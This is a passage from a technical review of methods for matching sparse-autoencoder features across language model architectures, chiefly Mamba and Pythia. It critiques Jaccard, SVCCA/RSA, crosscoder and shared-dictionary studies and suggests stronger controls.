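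The scores give some reason to suspect high firing rates. A feature that never fires would score zero, so the minimum of 0.234 means that the Mamba dictionary has no dead features. It's also unusual for the best matches of thousands of features to fall within such a narrow range. An SAE starts training with about half its features active on each token, and a weak L1 penalty or a short training run could leave many of them near that rate. But sparse features that match moderately well could produce the same range.

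Nagaraj and colleagues don't report firing rates, which are needed to tell whether chance explains the result. These would be easy to add, because calculating Jaccard similarity already requires counting how often each feature fires. A fuller test would shift Pythia's activation record by several thousand tokens relative to Mamba's and repeat the search. Every firing rate would stay the same, but the activations being compared would no longer come from the same text.

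The models and dictionaries also differ in size. Mamba-130M has almost twice as many parameters as Pythia-70M, and the larger Pythia dictionary provides more candidate matches for each Mamba feature. The study searched only for the best Pythia match for each Mamba feature. Since there are 12,288 Mamba features, at least 20,480 Pythia features aren't the best match for any of them, and the study doesn't examine whether those Pythia features have counterparts in Mamba.

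### The three outlying features

Nagaraj and colleagues inspected the three Mamba features that fell below the cut-off. The lowest-scoring one responds most strongly to the separators in web addresses. Another is the feature for "External links" headings. They suggest that features like these mark boundaries in a document and reset Mamba's recurrent state, making up for its lack of attention.

They didn't test this explanation by removing a feature or measuring the state. The "External links" feature also scored 0.3415, just below the cut-off, so its match in Pythia may be only slightly worse than the matches for thousands of "aligned" features.

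The third is the "junk drawer" feature, which they take as evidence that Mamba merges unrelated syntax because its memory is limited. This explanation fits poorly with Mamba's separate feature for web-address separators, since the model evidently has room for at least one specialised formatting feature.

The text samples for these features come from strong activations, but the Jaccard scores count every activation above zero. A feature that looks specific in its top samples may also fire weakly on many other tokens. These examples are useful, but three features from one small dictionary can't show how a recurrent bottleneck affects syntax in general.

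### Comparing the relations among features

Two models could represent the same concepts in different directions but keep the same relations among those concepts. For example, the features for "January" and "February" might be close together in both models and far from the feature for "angry". Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested pairs of transformers for this kind of similarity in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

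They first paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They then removed pairs that mainly responded to spaces, punctuation or special tokens, and pairs whose five strongest activations had no keyword in common. They also removed cases where several features shared one partner. About 10% to 30% of the pairs usually remained.

Two measures then compared the decoder directions of the remaining features:

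- **Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** reduces each set of directions to its main axes of variation. It then looks for linear combinations of these axes that correlate across the two models, and averages the highest correlations.
- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** calculates the distances between all pairs of features within each model. It then checks whether the two models rank these distances in a similar order.

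SVCCA and RSA can both compare models whose coordinates don't correspond. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues scored the same features after pairing them at random. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The match between individual distances, which RSA measures, is therefore well above chance but much weaker than one would expect from the SVCCA score.

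The team also compared groups of features that share a subject. Between a middle layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 emotion features (random baseline 0.15) and 0.59 for 228 time features (random baseline 0.05). SVCCA can fit small groups more easily by chance, so their scores should be judged against a higher baseline. In one comparison of Gemma models, 21 country features scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

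The method's main weakness is its filtering step, which excludes most features before the comparison and keeps those that already respond to similar words. The scores therefore can't measure what fraction of the two dictionaries overlaps. But the result doesn't depend on punctuation features, which contributed many of the closest matches in Wang and colleagues' study.

Lan and colleagues also found that a set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. So features that fire on the same tokens don't necessarily have similar relations to other features. Researchers could test this directly on Wang and colleagues' dictionaries, because Mamba and Pythia share the tokenizer that the pairing step requires. Comparing the two Pythia models trained from different seeds would provide a reference score.

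### Learning shared features with a crosscoder

All these methods match dictionaries that researchers trained separately, so differences between SAE training runs lower the scores. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for two models at once. It combines the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of models A and B on the same text into one set of feature strengths $f_i$, and reconstructs each model's activation with its own decoder directions:

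$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat{x}^B=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B .$$

If a feature contributes to only one model, its direction in the other should have a length near zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, express this as the relative decoder norm,

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and values near 1 and 0 indicate features specific to A and B.

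This training favours shared features. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A shared concept would lower the reconstruction error by 1 in each of the two models, while an exclusive concept would lower it by 1.5 in one model. Training would add the shared concept because it lowers the total error by 2, even though the exclusive concept would lower its own model's error more.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the dictionary into three fixed parts, one for shared features and one for each model's exclusive features. A feature reserved for model A receives no input from model B and can't contribute to B's reconstruction. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this version found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

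They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. In Qwen, they found a feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. In Llama, they found one for claims of American superiority, and in GPT-OSS, one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying these features changed the models' answers in the expected direction.

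Most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Across training runs with three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American superiority feature appeared only twice. The researchers fix the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number can't be used to estimate how much two models differ.

All four models are transformers. "Cross-architecture" here refers to differences between transformer designs, so the study provides no evidence about recurrence.

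A smaller study is closer to the comparison needed for recurrent models, because its two models were trained on the same text. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer mixture-of-experts transformer and an ordinary one with the same number of active parameters on about a billion tokens. Their best crosscoder had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

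They didn't train a second ordinary model from another seed, so some of these differences may not be due to the architecture. They also argue that a standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share, because many of its "shared" features have nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. But the coordinates of independently trained models don't correspond, so we should expect perpendicular directions even when a feature represents the same concept in both.

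Crosscoders can also understate the overlap between models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because an L1 penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. In a crosscoder, this penalty usually grows with the length of each decoder direction. If a feature contributes little to one model, training may shrink its decoder direction for that model to almost nothing, because keeping it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce reconstruction error.

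### A shared dictionary that includes a hybrid

No known crosscoder pairs Mamba or RWKV with a transformer. The closest work is *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four transformers with one to two billion parameters. It later added Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use Gated DeltaNet.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one list of features. Training selects the 128 active features using all the models jointly about half the time, and using a single randomly selected model otherwise. Each model's feature strengths must reconstruct its own activations and those of the other models. To add the hybrid, the team kept everything about the first four models fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder.

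The table compares the hybrid with transformers that the team added in the same way. The reference for reconstruction is each model's own SAE. The correlation is the median across features, with active features selected separately for each model.

| Model | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE | Correlation with the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers added later, average of four | 97.9% | 0.785 |
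| Hybrid added later | 97.2% | 0.784 |
| Hybrid trained with the others from the start | 96.0% | 0.784 |

The hybrid fits the shared dictionary about as well as the transformers do. When the team instead trained separate SAEs for the original four models and matched them afterwards, the median correlation was only 0.45. Even two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds reached only 0.77.

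Ognev and colleagues also include a chance baseline, which the Jaccard study lacks. They shuffled features among others that fire about equally often and repeated the comparison of the original four models 100 times. The chance correlation was about zero, so firing rates can't explain the agreement between those models.

The training itself can raise the correlation, because it rewards features that reconstruct other models' activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing this reward lowered the correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. The hybrid's encoder likewise learns to reproduce feature selections already determined by the transformers. Its success shows that the hybrid's residual stream contains the information these features need, but not that an SAE trained on the hybrid alone would find the same features.

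Shared features may also play different roles in each model. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly features respond to certain inputs and how strongly they influence certain outputs. Across pairs of the original transformers, these scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48. The hybrid also has attention layers, and the team used the residual stream late in the model, after several of those layers. The result therefore provides little evidence about a purely recurrent model such as Mamba.

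### Features found in only one architecture

Each method treats a feature that exists in only one architecture differently, and most can miss it or mistake it for something else.

| Method | Result for a feature found in only one architecture |
|---|---|
| Highest correlation | It gets a low score, but so can a noisy feature or a complex one that both models have |
| Highest Jaccard similarity | It can still get a high score if it fires often |
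| Relations among matched features | The filter probably removes it before the comparison |
| Standard crosscoder | It competes with shared features and may never appear |
| Crosscoder with reserved features | It has room to appear, but so do false positives |
| Shared dictionary with a model added later | It has no place unless an existing feature can represent it |

The choice of models can also hide differences. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) built a shared activation space for five transformers and trained an SAE on it. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often the result identified the right text among 4,096. They rejected models that scored 50% or less. The accepted models all scored at least 90%, and the rejected ones at most 5%. Excluding models that don't align means the study can't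 show what makes them different. The same test would still be an easy first check for Mamba or RWKV.

Small samples can also make features appear specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues classified a feature as specific if only one of their four transformers used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. When they increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these features were still specific, 36% were shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model.

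A stronger test for an architecture-specific feature would begin by retraining the SAE with different seeds, because Paulo and Belrose found that many features don't reappear when only the seed changes. Gerasimov and colleagues add that these unstable features individually have little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. An unmatched Mamba feature is more interesting if it appears in several retrained dictionaries and removing it changes Mamba's predictions.

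The feature should also appear in Mamba models trained from other seeds and be missing from several transformers trained on the same text. A crosscoder trained on two Pythia models with different seeds would show how many "exclusive" features arise when the architecture is the same. If a Mamba-Pythia crosscoder found more than that, only the excess would suggest an effect of architecture.

Even then, the transformer might contain the same information in another form. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature exclusive to one model is a distinct representation of a concept that the other model may still encode. To check this, researchers could train a linear probe to predict the Mamba feature's activation from Pythia's whole residual vector. If the probe succeeded on new text, the information would be present in Pythia but spread across several features. If it failed at every layer, the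 evidence that the two models represent different information would be much stronger.
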